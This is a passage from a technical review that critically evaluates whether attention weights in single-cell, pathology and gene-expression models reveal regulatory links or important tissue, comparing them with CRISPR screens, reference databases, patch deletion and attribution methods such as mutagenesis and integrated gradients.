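$$E_{gt}=\frac{1}{CH}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\alpha^{(c,k)}_{gt}$$

where α is the weight from gene g to gene t in head k for cell c, H is the number of heads and C the number of cells. Researchers read a high score, called an attention edge, as a possible regulatory link. The score from g to t differs from the score from t to g, but this doesn't settle which gene regulates the other. A factor helps to predict its target and the target helps to predict the factor, so training could reward attention in either direction.

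Theodoris and colleagues wrote that Geneformer had learned to encode "network hierarchy in the model's attention weights" without labels. scGPT's developers also presented network inference as a use of their model. Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) write in *scPRINT* that scGPT's code infers networks using data from cells with a perturbed gene, which it compares with a baseline.

The best laboratory evidence for Geneformer came from deleting genes from its input, not from attention. Theodoris and colleagues deleted one gene at a time from the gene lists that represent heart muscle cells and measured how far the vectors of the remaining genes moved. TEAD4, a new candidate, was among the 25 genes with the most significant effect. When they knocked it out in lab-grown heart tissue, the tissue contracted with less force. This knockout tested the biological claim, since the deletions tested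 only what the model's representations depend on.

### Known links and measured responses

Researchers have two main ways to check a proposed link. They can look it up in a curated reference such as TRRUST, which lists 8,427 pairs of transcription factors and targets from published experiments. They can also run a CRISPR screen, in which they change a gene's expression and measure which other genes change. CRISPR activation raises the gene's expression, and CRISPR interference, the method used to test Enformer's enhancers, can lower it.

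Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, used these checks to test separately whether attention edges recover known regulatory links and whether they predict which genes respond when researchers perturb one gene. The answers can differ. If gene A activates B and B activates C, reducing A's expression may lower C's, although A does not regulate C directly. A direct target of A may also barely respond if another factor compensates.

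Most of the results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a random true case gets a higher score than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Do attention edges recover known links?

Kendiukhov mainly used a version of Geneformer with 18 layers of 18 heads. On 497 human brain cells, attention edges averaged over all layers scored 0.543 against TRRUST, but those from layer 13 scored 0.694. (The layers are numbered from 0.) An earlier version of the study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), has a long supplement with results for K562, the leukemia cell line, and for STRING, a database of proteins that interact:

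| Layer | TRRUST, brain | TRRUST, K562 | STRING, K562 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.552 | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.691 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.686 | 0.546 |
| 8 | 0.529 | 0.631 | 0.530 |
| 13 | 0.694 | 0.708 | 0.574 |
| 15 | 0.631 | 0.750 | 0.525 |
| 17 | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.485 |
| Correlation of gene activity | – | 0.649 | 0.562 |

Kendiukhov concludes that early layers capture protein interactions and late layers capture regulation. The trend is statistically significant but uneven. In the K562 data, layers 1 and 4 recover regulatory links better than the last layer, and the best layer for K562 is one of the weaker late layers in the brain data.

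A score of 0.694 is clearly better than chance, but a biologist could not use it to get a short list of candidates. If a transcription factor has one known target among 2,000 genes, about 600 other genes would rank above the target on average.

Some of the signal also comes from properties of single genes. In a related test on K562, layer 13 scored 0.66. After Kendiukhov removed the part of each edge that gene-expression statistics could explain, the score fell to 0.54, which removed about three quarters of the signal above chance. When the TRRUST links were shuffled but each gene kept its number of links, the score was still 0.63, so much of the 0.66 came from identifying genes with many links. However, controlling only for the correlation between the two genes' activities left 97% of the association between attention and TRRUST. The word "co-expression" in the preprint's title is therefore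 misleading, and Kendiukhov acknowledges in the supplement that the expression of individual genes is the larger confounder.

Testing each factor separately removes the advantage of recognising well-connected factors. Kendiukhov found nine factors with at least four known targets in the data. At layer 13, their average score was 0.654, and all nine scored above 0.5. This is the study's best evidence that attention contains some information about direct targets, although nine factors is a small sample. In RPE1, a retinal cell line, the average over 54 factors was only 0.559, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

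### Does grouping cells by state help?

A regulatory link may be active in one type of cell and absent in others, so averaging over a mixed sample can dilute it. To avoid this, Kendiukhov clusters the cells by state, scores every gene pair within each cluster and keeps, for example, each pair's highest score. If a pair scores 0.8 in one cluster and 0 in four others of the same size, the average is 0.16 but the maximum is 0.8.

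Kendiukhov reports that grouping cells into five to seven clusters improved the recovery of TRRUST links in brain data by a factor of up to 1.85. The supplement gives the same ratio for a simulation of 600 cells in six states, where the F1 score rose from 0.486 to 0.900. According to the published methods section, the procedure scores pairs within each cluster by correlation, not attention. The 1.85 figure is therefore poor evidence that grouping improves attention maps.

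The supplement includes a test on real attention from the 497 brain cells. The largest gain from grouping was at layer 8, where the AUROC rose by 0.060 from only 0.529. Grouping made no difference at layer 13, the best layer. The gain at layer 8 is probably somewhat overestimated, because the table shows the best of several ways to combine the clusters for each layer.

### Predicting which genes respond

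For the second question, Kendiukhov used a CRISPR interference screen of more than 640,000 K562 cells. The attention edges came from 2,000 control cells. For each of 280 perturbed genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention edge with the perturbed gene and checked whether the genes that responded to the perturbation ranked near the top. Ranking by attention in layer 13, which was chosen in advance from the brain data, scored 0.704. Ranking by the correlation between the genes' activities scored 0.703.

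Statistics of single genes did much better. Across 151 perturbations, variance, which measures how much a gene's activity differs between cells, scored 0.881. A gene's average activity scored about 0.84, and its dropout, the share of cells in which sequencing did not detect it, scored about 0.81. In a supplementary comparison on 269 perturbations, variance scored 0.887 and the best attention layer scored 0.787.

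Ranking genes by variance gives the same list whichever gene researchers knock down, so it cannot show what a particular factor regulates. It still succeeds because the same kinds of genes tend to respond to many perturbations, or at least to change enough for the screen to detect. An attention score of 0.704 could arise the same way if the edges partly reflect which genes are variable.

### Does attention add anything?

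Attention could still contain information about specific pairs that variance lacks. To test this, Kendiukhov fitted a logistic regression to predict whether gene t responds when gene g is perturbed:

$$\log\frac{p_{gt}}{1-p_{gt}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{mean}_t+\beta_2\,\text{variance}_t+\beta_3\,\text{dropout}_t+\beta_4E_{gt}$$

Only the last term depends on g. Kendiukhov trained the model with and without that term on four fifths of the perturbations and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every perturbation had been in a test set. The data covered 280 perturbations and 1,999 genes, or 559,720 perturbation-gene pairs, of which 2.8% were responses.

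| Predictors | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene-level features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change when correlation is added | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

The 95% interval for the effect of adding attention in K562 runs from −0.001 to 0, so even a small improvement is unlikely. The result held when the test genes were not in the regression's training data, and when Kendiukhov replaced the regression with decision trees, which can combine predictors in more complex ways. The largest gain on any measure was 0.009 in the area under the precision-recall curve, an increase of less than 4%.

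Kendiukhov also compared each responding gene with non-responding genes of similar average activity, variance and dropout. Attention still scored 0.609 in K562, but adding it to the gene-level features again changed nothing. The matched genes probably still differed in ways that the gene-level features captured, because attention should have added something if the matching had removed all gene-level differences.

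The test might have found nothing because it could not detect a real signal. To check this, Kendiukhov simulated a screen with 300 genes and 20 transcription factors, each with six to eight direct targets, and ran the same procedure using pairwise scores. Adding these scores raised the AUROC by between 0.45 and 0.52. With shuffled targets, the change was between −0.04 and +0.06.

The simulation shows that the procedure works in an easy case. Kendiukhov had rescaled every gene to the same variance, which removed the competing signal that dominates the real data, and the planted links were strong enough for nearly perfect prediction. The simulation does not show that the procedure would detect a weak regulatory signal alongside a predictor as strong as variance. A harder simulation would keep the differences in variance and gradually weaken the planted links.

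### Switching off the heads that match known regulation

Kendiukhov next ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each recovered TRRUST links, set the output of selected heads to zero, and measured how well the resulting attention edges predicted responses.

| Heads removed | AUROC | Significant change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| 5 best matches to TRRUST | 0.704 | No |
| 20 best matches | 0.703 | No |
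| 50 best matches | 0.701 | No |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | Yes |
| 50 random heads | about 0.704 | No |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. The last row, which appears only in the supplement, makes this hard to accept. If random heads mattered more, removing 50 of them should do at least as much damage as removing 20, but it did less. The drop to 0.697 after removing 20 more likely reflects which heads happened to be sampled.

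Another problem with the measurement is that removing all the heads in layer 14 changed the score by exactly zero, as did switching off the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15. This would happen if Kendiukhov read the attention edges from layer 13, because later computation cannot alter that layer's attention map. Any TRRUST-matching heads in later layers could not then have affected the score, and the layer scores suggest that there are many.

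The experiment also does not test the dependence claim, which is about the model's output. Geneformer's output is its prediction of hidden genes, but the experiment measures how well one layer's attention edges match a CRISPR screen. In a separate test, disrupting the heads that best matched TRRUST shifted the model's output scores 23 times as far as disrupting the same number of random heads. This suggests that Geneformer relies on those heads more than on most others when it predicts genes, although heads near the end of the network may shift the output more just because few layers follow them.

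For scGPT, Kendiukhov measured the effect of removing heads on the recovery of TRRUST links. One experiment removed 20 of the model's 96 heads during its computation, so that later layers also changed:

| Tissue | All heads | Change without the 20 best matches | Change without 20 random heads (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.799 | −0.039 | −0.063 ± 0.041 |
| Kidney | 0.795 | −0.046 | −0.077 ± 0.054 |
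| Brain | 0.781 | −0.101 | −0.067 ± 0.045 |

Removing the best-matching heads did no more damage than removing random heads, except in brain, where the extra damage was within the random variation. Unlike in Geneformer, both kinds of removal lowered the score noticeably. In a simpler experiment, Kendiukhov left the computation unchanged and omitted the 50 best heads from the average, which lowered the score by only 0.002 to 0.003. The other 46 heads must therefore contain nearly the same information about TRRUST. With that much redundancy, removing a few heads is a weak test of whether the model uses them. The shared information may also be about single genes, such as which ones are highly active, rather than links between genes.

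### Other cells and other screens

How attention compares with correlation varies a great deal between datasets. The table gives the AUROC of Geneformer's attention edges minus that of correlation, from the supplement:

| Screen | Perturbed genes | Layer 6 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562, genes switched down | 280 | +0.002 | +0.001 | +0.040 |
| RPE1, genes switched down | 1,167 | +0.118 | +0.036 | +0.090 |
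| K562, labelled as genes switched up | 77 | −0.098 | −0.106 | not given |

In RPE1, attention clearly outperforms correlation, scoring 0.748 against 0.658 at layer 15. But variance alone scores 0.866 there, and attention contributes almost nothing in the test of added value. Kendiukhov explains attention's lead over correlation by arguing that attention is a better stand-in for the gene-level features. The lead also depends on which genes are ranked. In one check on RPE1, correlation led by 0.024 with 3,309 genes, but attention led by 0.168 when Kendiukhov kept only the 2,000 most variable.

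In another K562 screen, by Adamson and colleagues, attention does worse than correlation, scoring 0.55 against 0.65. Kendiukhov describes this screen as CRISPR activation, which turns genes up, but that label appears to be wrong because the original 2016 experiments used CRISPR interference, which turns genes down. The result still shows that attention can do worse than correlation, but it is not evidence about turning genes up.

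The study also gives two incompatible results for the main K562 screen. It reports a tie at layer 13, with a difference of 0.001, and later an average advantage for attention of 0.060 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.080). Both use 280 perturbations. The second figure comes from resampling the perturbations, which estimates uncertainty and should not move the average from 0.001 to 0.060. Kendiukhov does not say which layer this figure describes, and it does not match the advantage of 0.040 at layer 15. The tie is the safer figure for a fair comparison because Kendiukhov chose layer 13 before examining the K562 data. A researcher who picks the best of 18 layers afterwards will usually find some advantage.

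### How far do the negative results reach?

Predicting responses is a poor test of whether attention finds direct regulators, because most genes that respond to a perturbation may be indirect targets. A score that identified only the direct ones could be correct and still add little to the prediction. Kendiukhov makes the same point and limits the negative conclusion to predicting responses. The February version went further and suggested that Geneformer's training had put no recoverable regulatory structure into its attention. A summary for a general audience, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* (2026), said that extracting networks from attention "fails at every level that matters".

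Curated references have the opposite weakness. TRRUST contains direct links but only a small fraction of them. The 2,000 genes in the K562 analysis form about 4 million ordered pairs, and TRRUST lists just 175 of these. Real links that nobody has published count as false, so a method is penalized for finding them. In one test on brain cells, attention scored 0.524, about the same as the established network-inference programs GENIE3 (0.523) and GRNBoost2 (0.526). When every method scores close to chance, the reference may be at fault, particularly if its links come from other tissues.

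How Kendiukhov built the edges also matters. The main tests average the 18 heads of a layer, and in protein models averaging all the heads was the worst way to find contacts. Geneformer's five best heads scored 0.70 to 0.75 against TRRUST in K562, while the mean over all heads was 0.58. The added-value test does not rule out a useful signal in a few heads. It also used attention from control cells only, while scGPT's procedure also uses perturbed cells.

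Including the value vectors did not help. Kendiukhov compared the head outputs for each pair of genes, and the best layer scored 0.587 at predicting responses. But two genes can have similar outputs because both attend to the same third gene. A more direct test of what one gene passes to another would have been to multiply the attention weight between them by the length of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT.

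### More favourable evaluations

Kalfon and colleagues trained a model, scPRINT, on more than 50 million cells specifically to infer gene networks from attention. They compared it with scGPT, Geneformer and two other methods on 26 cell types, using as a reference Omnipath, a collection of about 90,000 links, mostly from the literature. On average, scPRINT recovered 67% more links than GENIE3, and scGPT recovered 42% more than GENIE3. In the scPRINT networks, 20% of the transcription factors with available data had connections enriched for their targets in ENCODE, a large project that maps where proteins bind DNA. scGPT's networks showed no such enrichment.

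The results were less favourable with experimental data. On embryonic stem cells, scPRINT did best, but scGPT and Geneformer were sometimes worse than random guessing. On a genome-wide K562 screen, GENIE3 beat scPRINT until Kalfon and colleagues used part of the screen's results to choose scPRINT's attention heads. Heads chosen with Omnipath did not help on that screen, and they infer that different heads match different kinds of reference. A researcher therefore needs some known links of the right kind before the attention maps are useful, just as protein researchers need a few known structures to find the contact heads.

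Kalfon and colleagues also reversed the direction of every network when comparing it with Omnipath, but not when using the stem-cell data. They did this because the two references differ in how many targets each regulator has. The adjustment is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means that a biologist cannot tell from the direction of an attention edge which of the two genes is the regulator.

Ota's *Central Dogma Transformer II*, whose attention to DNA favoured CTCF sites, also has attention between genes. Ota trained it on a K562 screen but held out five perturbed genes, including GFI1B, a regulator with hundreds of known targets. The attention analysis recovered these targets 6.6 times as often as random selection would. This is a stronger result than most, because the training data did not include the GFI1B perturbation. But Kendiukhov's results suggest that random genes are too easy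 a comparison, because the genes that respond to GFI1B are probably more variable than average. A comparison with genes of similar variance and activity would show how much of the enrichment is specific to GFI1B.

Some developers now make narrower claims. *ADInteractome* (2026) uses attention to rank gene interactions in Alzheimer's disease, but treats the ranking as a source of hypotheses and does not take an individual raw weight as direct evidence of a molecular interaction. *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) finds the performance of single-cell models at inferring gene regulation "far from satisfactory" and attributes this to training them to reconstruct gene activity. Such training does not require a model to distinguish a regulator from a gene whose activity merely rises and falls with the target's.

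The residual stream may contain more regulatory information than the attention maps. In *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models* (2026), Kendiukhov measured how similar the vectors of two genes are in each layer of scGPT. Adding these similarities to expression statistics raised the AUROC for TRRUST links from 0.505 to 0.627 in kidney and from 0.649 to 0.691 in immune cells. The gain remained when either the transcription factors or the targets in the test set were new to the classifier, but it was at most 0.003 when both were new. The method therefore offers little help with links between a factor and a target that are both missing from the reference.

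## Do attention scores identify what matters in models of tissue and patients?

A scanned tissue slide contains billions of pixels, too many for most networks to process at once, so researchers cut it into thousands of small patches. Only the whole slide has a label, such as a diagnosis or mutation, a setting called multiple-instance learning. The model is trained to predict that label from the patches by attention pooling, the design with a single attention layer just before the output. This layer gives each patch a weight, and papers usually show the weights as a heat map over the tissue.

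An encoder, usually a large network trained beforehand, turns each patch i into a vector z_i, and the attention layer gives that vector a weight a_i. If the classifier that receives the weighted average is linear, its output before conversion to a probability is

$$L=\sum_i a_i s_i+b,\qquad s_i=w\cdot z_i$$

where w and b are learned and s_i is patch i's score for the answer "yes".

This looks like the best case for using attention as an explanation. The formula is the same as for the one-layer text classifiers, but the basic design has no recurrent network mixing the vectors, so a_i s_i is exactly what patch i adds to the output.

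However, the heat map shows only the attention weights a_i. Suppose three patches have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 2, 3 and −1, with b = 0. The output is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Removing the first patch rescales the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25 but leaves the output at 2, because that patch's score equals the weighted average for the slide. Removing the second patch lowers the output to 1.57, even though it has half the weight of the first.

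Because the encoder condenses about 50,000 pixels into one vector, a large weight could reflect the shape of the cell nuclei, the staining or a fold in the tissue. *SCALE* (2026) points out that attention maps in pathology show where the evidence is concentrated but not which features of the tissue drive the decision.

Some models also let patches exchange information before pooling, which can make the attention map much less accurate. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on lymph node slides in which pathologists had outlined the tumours. A model with plain attention pooling detected cancer with an AUROC of 0.987, and its attention scores identified tumour patches with an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.932. A transformer-based model detected cancer slightly better (AUROC 0.999), but its attention scores had an AUPRC of only 0.282.

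Even the colour scale can mislead, because a common procedure stretches each slide's weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If 10,000 patches in a healthy slide all have weights between 0.00009 and 0.00011, some will still appear in the brightest colour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022), which scaled its maps this way, found strong false-positive regions in the attention maps of tumour-free slides.

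### What happens when researchers delete patches?

Attention pooling accepts any number of patches, so researchers can delete some without filling the gap with artificial tissue. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) used this to compare six ways of making heat maps. As in the erasure test on GPT-2, they removed patches in both orders, highest-scored first and lowest-scored first. They removed 1% at a time and scored each map by the area between the two output curves. The comparison covered 60 settings (ten datasets, two encoders and three model designs), with tasks ranging from detecting tumours to predicting survival.

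Three methods were consistently better than the rest. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ranked the six methods and a random order on each slide. The average rank was 1.8 for running the model on each patch alone, 2.1 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 2.8 for integrated gradients. Attention and two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. In many settings, attention was hardly better than the random order. Attention did better in classification, especially in detecting tumours in lymph nodes, where it did not differ significantly from integrated gradients in two settings.

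Running the model on single patches may work so well because it ranks them by the part of the formula that the heat map omits. A patch on its own always has an attention weight of 1, so with a linear classifier the output is s_i + b, and the attention weights don't affect the ranking.

The test favours methods whose scores have a sign, because it rewards a ranking that puts evidence against the prediction at the bottom. This cannot fully explain attention's poor result, since gradient × input also has a sign and did about as badly. Attention's lack of a sign is still a practical problem. In a model that predicted a score for defective DNA repair in breast cancer, the attention map highlighted much the same structures as the better methods, but it could not show which raised the predicted score and which lowered it.

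Chraki and colleagues used artificial data to measure the effect of the missing sign. Each "slide" was a collection of handwritten digits, and a rule determined both its label and whether each digit counted for or against that label. In one task, the label was positive if the collection contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. In the other, it depended on whether the collection contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

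| Ranking of the digits | Consecutive digits: evidence for | Consecutive digits: for and against | 8s and 9s: evidence for | 8s and 9s: for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.306 | 0.312 |
| Attention | 0.769 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.531 |
| Model run on each digit alone | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.879 | 0.877 |

Attention identifies the supporting digits almost as well as the single-digit method, but does much worse when opposing digits also count. To score opposing evidence, Chraki and colleagues reverse the attention ranking, so that the items with the lowest weights count as the strongest opposing evidence. This is a poor measure because a low weight usually means that an item is irrelevant, but the weights offer no better way to find opposing evidence.

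Researchers removed patches from breast cancer slides, starting with the most attended, and found that the confidence of a standard attention-pooling model did not fall steadily. Under that model's formula, removing a patch with a below-average score raises confidence, however large the patch's weight. The researchers' own model learns a second set of weights that favours opposing evidence, and its confidence fell smoothly as patches were removed. But they ranked its patches by the difference between the two sets of weights, so the result does not show that its ordinary attention map is faithful.

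Deleting tissue that experts consider important can also reveal problems that a plausible attention map would hide. In *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained attention-pooling models to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The best one, built on the UNI encoder, classified every test slide correctly. They then removed every patch that overlapped a tumour, so the right answer became "no cancer". The UNI model gave that answer for only 73% of the slides, and for 59% of those that had contained large tumours. Models built on two other encoders, CTransPath and Virchow2, gave it for 92%, although they had been less accurate on the intact slides.

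Kaczmarzyk and colleagues conclude that the UNI model uses tissue outside the tumour. They suspect that the cancer alters its surroundings, since removing a wider margin made the model more likely to predict "no cancer". A few tumour cells outside the pathologists' outlines could also explain this. The experiment shows that the tissue left after removing the tumour is enough for a positive prediction, but not that the original prediction depended on it. The tumour may have received nearly all the attention in the intact slide, with softmax giving that weight to other patches only after the tumour was removed. The original heat map could therefore have recorded the weights accurately without showing that the model would still predict cancer when the tumour was gone.

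### Attention and gene activity in glioblastoma

Deleting a region tests whether a model depends on it. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether attention falls on biologically distinctive tissue. It compared attention maps with spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at thousands of known spots in a piece of tissue. These measurements are independent of the image, so they are a more objective check than asking a pathologist whether a map looks right.

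They trained attention-pooling models to predict five genetic alterations from slides of 171 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, and tested them on another 107 patients. Five of the six encoders were pretrained on large collections of pathology slides, and the sixth, ResNet50, on everyday photographs. They then applied the models to 18 tumour samples with about 69,000 measured spots. In each sample, they compared the 10% of spots that received the most attention to the 10% that received the least, using 87 signatures ranging from single genes to pathways (sets of genes that work together in a process such as DNA repair).

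They measured the differences by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.329 for pathways and 0.055 for individual genes. If the values follow bell curves, these averages correspond to AUROCs of about 0.59 and 0.52. Even the pathway values overlap heavily between high-attention and low-attention spots, although the comparison uses only the two extremes of each map. The pathways with the largest differences involved DNA repair, energy production and cell division, which suggests that attention tends to be higher in actively growing tumour.

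Srikanthan and colleagues infer that attention captures coordinated programs of many genes rather than single molecular events. Part of the difference between pathways and single genes may come from measurement noise, which is large for a single gene at a single spot and shrinks when averaged over a pathway. Noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because sets of genes that mark particular cell types also average out noise, yet their average d was only 0.068. That comparison is uneven, though, because the 13 pathways were chosen for their relevance to cancer, while several of the cell types were immune cells that received little attention.

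The study also lacks a comparison with an untrained attention layer, which would show how much of the agreement comes from the encoder alone. This comparison matters because some of the models were barely better than chance. The best single-task model for detecting extra copies of the gene PDGFRA, one of the alterations, had an AUROC of 0.548 in cross-validation. Srikanthan and colleagues acknowledge that attention may be linked to gene activity only through shared features of the tissue's appearance. If a model attended to any dense tumour, the regions it attended to would show higher activity in cell-division pathways whether or not it had learned to recognise a mutation.

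### Smooth maps and biological maps

A map with large continuous regions looks more convincing than a scattered one. Srikanthan and colleagues measured this continuity using Moran's I, which tests whether neighbouring spots have similar values:

$$I=\frac{N}{\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here x_i is the attention at spot i, x̄ is the average over all N spots, and c_ij is 1 if two spots are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Two neighbours with attention both above or both below the average raise I, and two on opposite sides of the average lower it. For four spots in a row, attention values of 1, 1, 0, 0 give an I of 0.33, and 1, 0, 1, 0 give −1. On a large map, a random arrangement gives an I close to 0, and broad patches of similar attention bring it closer to 1.

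| Encoder | Moran's I | Average d for pathways |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.595 | 0.161 |
| Average of the five pathology encoders | 0.464 | 0.363 |
| CONCH v1.5, the least smooth | 0.363 | 0.403 |

The smoothest maps agreed least with the pathways. Srikanthan and colleagues think ResNet50 highlights broad differences, such as those between tumour and normal tissue, while the pathology encoders pick out smaller, more specific regions. Six encoders provide only weak evidence that smoothness makes a map worse, but they do show that a smooth map can be less biologically specific than a scattered one.

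Smoothness also affects the significance tests. Srikanthan and colleagues report significant differences for 78% of the pathway comparisons, but their test treats the spots as independent. Neighbouring spots resemble each other, so the samples contain less information than the same number of independent spots would, and some of these differences may not be real.

The choice of encoder can reverse the biological interpretation. Models using GigaPath attended more to tissue with active neuronal genes (d = 0.355), while those using H-Optimus-1 attended less to it (d = −0.200). Yet their average AUROCs on the external patients were similar (0.718 and 0.740). A researcher who used only one of these encoders might have reached a different conclusion about whether neurons were important, depending on which one they used.

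Other methods may recover more of the biology than attention does from the same model. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained models to predict the total activity of a gene in a region of breast cancer tissue, then compared heat maps from several methods with the gene's measured activity at each spot. For the gene FASN, the three methods that did best in the deletion tests reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of four slides. Attention had consistently lower correlations for both FASN and a second gene, ERBB2. Four slides and two genes are a small sample, but this is a more direct test than the glioblastoma comparison because the measured gene is the one the model predicts.

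### Attention against importance in ADHD

*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (Ali, 2026) tested attention against the model's own behaviour. The data were measurements of gene activity in the blood of 76 people, 39 with ADHD and 37 without, including 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had the diagnosis. The model was a graph attention network, in which each gene collects information from related genes, weighted by attention. The model then averages all the genes equally rather than pooling them by attention, so its weights are more like the attention edges of single-cell models.

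Ali scored each gene in three ways. The attention score was the average weight on the gene's links. Permutation importance was the drop in AUROC when Ali shuffled that gene's values among people the model had not trained on. The third score, SHAP, approximates Shapley values by changing the input and measuring how the output changes.

Across 475 genes, attention had a rank correlation of −0.35 with permutation importance and −0.22 with SHAP, so the genes with the most attention tended to matter less to the prediction. Permutation importance and SHAP correlated only weakly with each other (0.27). None of the 20 genes with the most attention were in the top 20 by either measure.

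For each method's top 100 genes, the correlation between attention and permutation importance was −0.57. Caution is needed because selecting genes for high rank can itself create a negative correlation. Two unrelated rankings of 475 genes would have an expected correlation of about −0.58 among the genes in the top 100 of either ranking. The weaker correlations across all the genes are not affected by this selection.

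Ali suggests that attention may have reflected a technical signal, such as the total amount of RNA in a sample, or the way the genes were connected. Several genes that attention highlighted rose and fell with markers of many unrelated blood cell types, which fits a technical cause better than a cell-type signal. But Ali selected those genes by how much their attention differed between people with and without ADHD, whereas the negative correlations use average attention.

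The number of neighbours each gene has could explain the correlations more simply. In a standard graph attention network, the weights that a gene assigns to its neighbours sum to 1, so they average 0.5 for a gene with two neighbours and 0.02 for a gene with 50, whatever the data. A gene with many neighbours also passes its value to more of the network, so shuffling that value may harm the predictions more. Together, these effects would produce a negative correlation even if attention had learned nothing about ADHD. Comparing genes with the same number of neighbours would test this.

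More seriously, the model may not have learned anything about ADHD either. Its AUROC was 0.644, against an average of 0.613 for models trained on shuffled diagnoses, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.327). Its importance scores may therefore reflect chance patterns in a small dataset. The attention results were also unstable. After Ali corrected errors that had let information leak between training and test data, almost all the highlighted genes changed, while overall accuracy changed much less.

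The glioblastoma and ADHD studies are compatible because the first compares attention with biology and the second compares it with what the prediction depends on. A model could attend to dividing tumour cells in every slide and still base its predictions on differences among a few patches with small weights. The deletion experiments are better evidence than the ADHD study of what tissue models depend on, because they test models that use attention pooling, many of which predict well. Srikanthan and colleagues did not delete any patches, so nobody knows whether the biologically distinctive regions in their maps affected the mutation predictions.

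## How can a scientist find out what a prediction depended on?

Researchers learned what tissue models depend on by deleting patches from a slide and running the model again. Similar methods exist for proteins, DNA and single cells. Other methods change or decompose the network instead of the input. These methods measure different things, so two of them can give different scores for the same prediction without either being wrong.

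| Method | Question | Cost for a sequence of L positions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In silico* mutagenesis | How does the output change when one position changes? | 3L + 1 runs for DNA, 19L + 1 for proteins | Misses positions that can stand in for each other |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from a baseline input comes from each position? | Usually tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes, whatever L is | Scores depend on the baseline and the path |
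| Dependency map | How does changing one position alter the model's predictions at the others? | Same as mutagenesis | Links positions that predict each other but do not interact |
| Ablation | Does the output depend on this head or block? | One run per part | Other parts compensate, or the network receives unnatural values |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which learned features are active in a layer? | Hours of training per layer | Features match biological labels that the prediction does not depend on |

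### *In silico* mutagenesis

DNA has four bases, so every position has three alternatives. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* changed 80 positions in each promoter, one at a time, and ran its model on the 240 resulting sequences. Doing the same for Enformer's whole input would take 589,824 mutated sequences.

Researchers usually combine the results for one position into a single score. Suppose a model predicts an activity of 0.8 with the original base, A, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 with the others. The yeast study takes the average drop, which is 0.4. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* subtracts the average of all four predictions instead, which would give 0.3. For the original base, the second score is always three quarters of the first, so both methods rank positions in the same order.

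*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* explains that a gradient can estimate all 3L results at once. The estimated effect of replacing A with G is the gradient for G minus the gradient for A at that position, and a single forward and backward pass gives these gradients for the whole sequence. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes at a steady rate as the input moves from one base to the other.

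Mutagenesis and plain gradients can both miss important positions when the sequence contains redundant evidence. Suppose a model predicts that a gene is active if at least one of two copies of a motif is intact:

$$f(a,b)=\min(a+b,\,1)$$

Here a and b are 1 for an intact copy and 0 for a broken one. If both copies are intact, breaking either leaves the output at 1, so mutagenesis gives each copy a score of 0. The gradients are also 0, because the output is at its ceiling. Yet breaking both lowers the output to 0. Researchers can look for such cases by mutating positions in pairs, but 80 positions have 28,440 double mutants.

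Testing whole motifs takes less computation. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. Removing a motif tests whether the prediction depends on it, inserting it into random DNA tests whether it is enough by itself, and moving it tests whether its position matters. Researchers average the results over many random sequences because any one may contain another motif by chance.

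Nagai and colleagues warn that these experiments rely on the model making sensible predictions for sequences unlike its training data. If it doesn't, the result still describes the model but may be wrong about the cell.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients can give credit to redundant positions, because it follows the output all the way from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. The score for input i is

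$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example with two motifs, the baseline can be an input in which both are broken. As α rises from 0 to 1, a and b rise together. The output's slope with respect to each is 1 until both reach 0.5, where the output hits its ceiling, and 0 after that. Each motif therefore scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. This equality, called completeness, holds for any differentiable model, apart from small errors in computing the integral.

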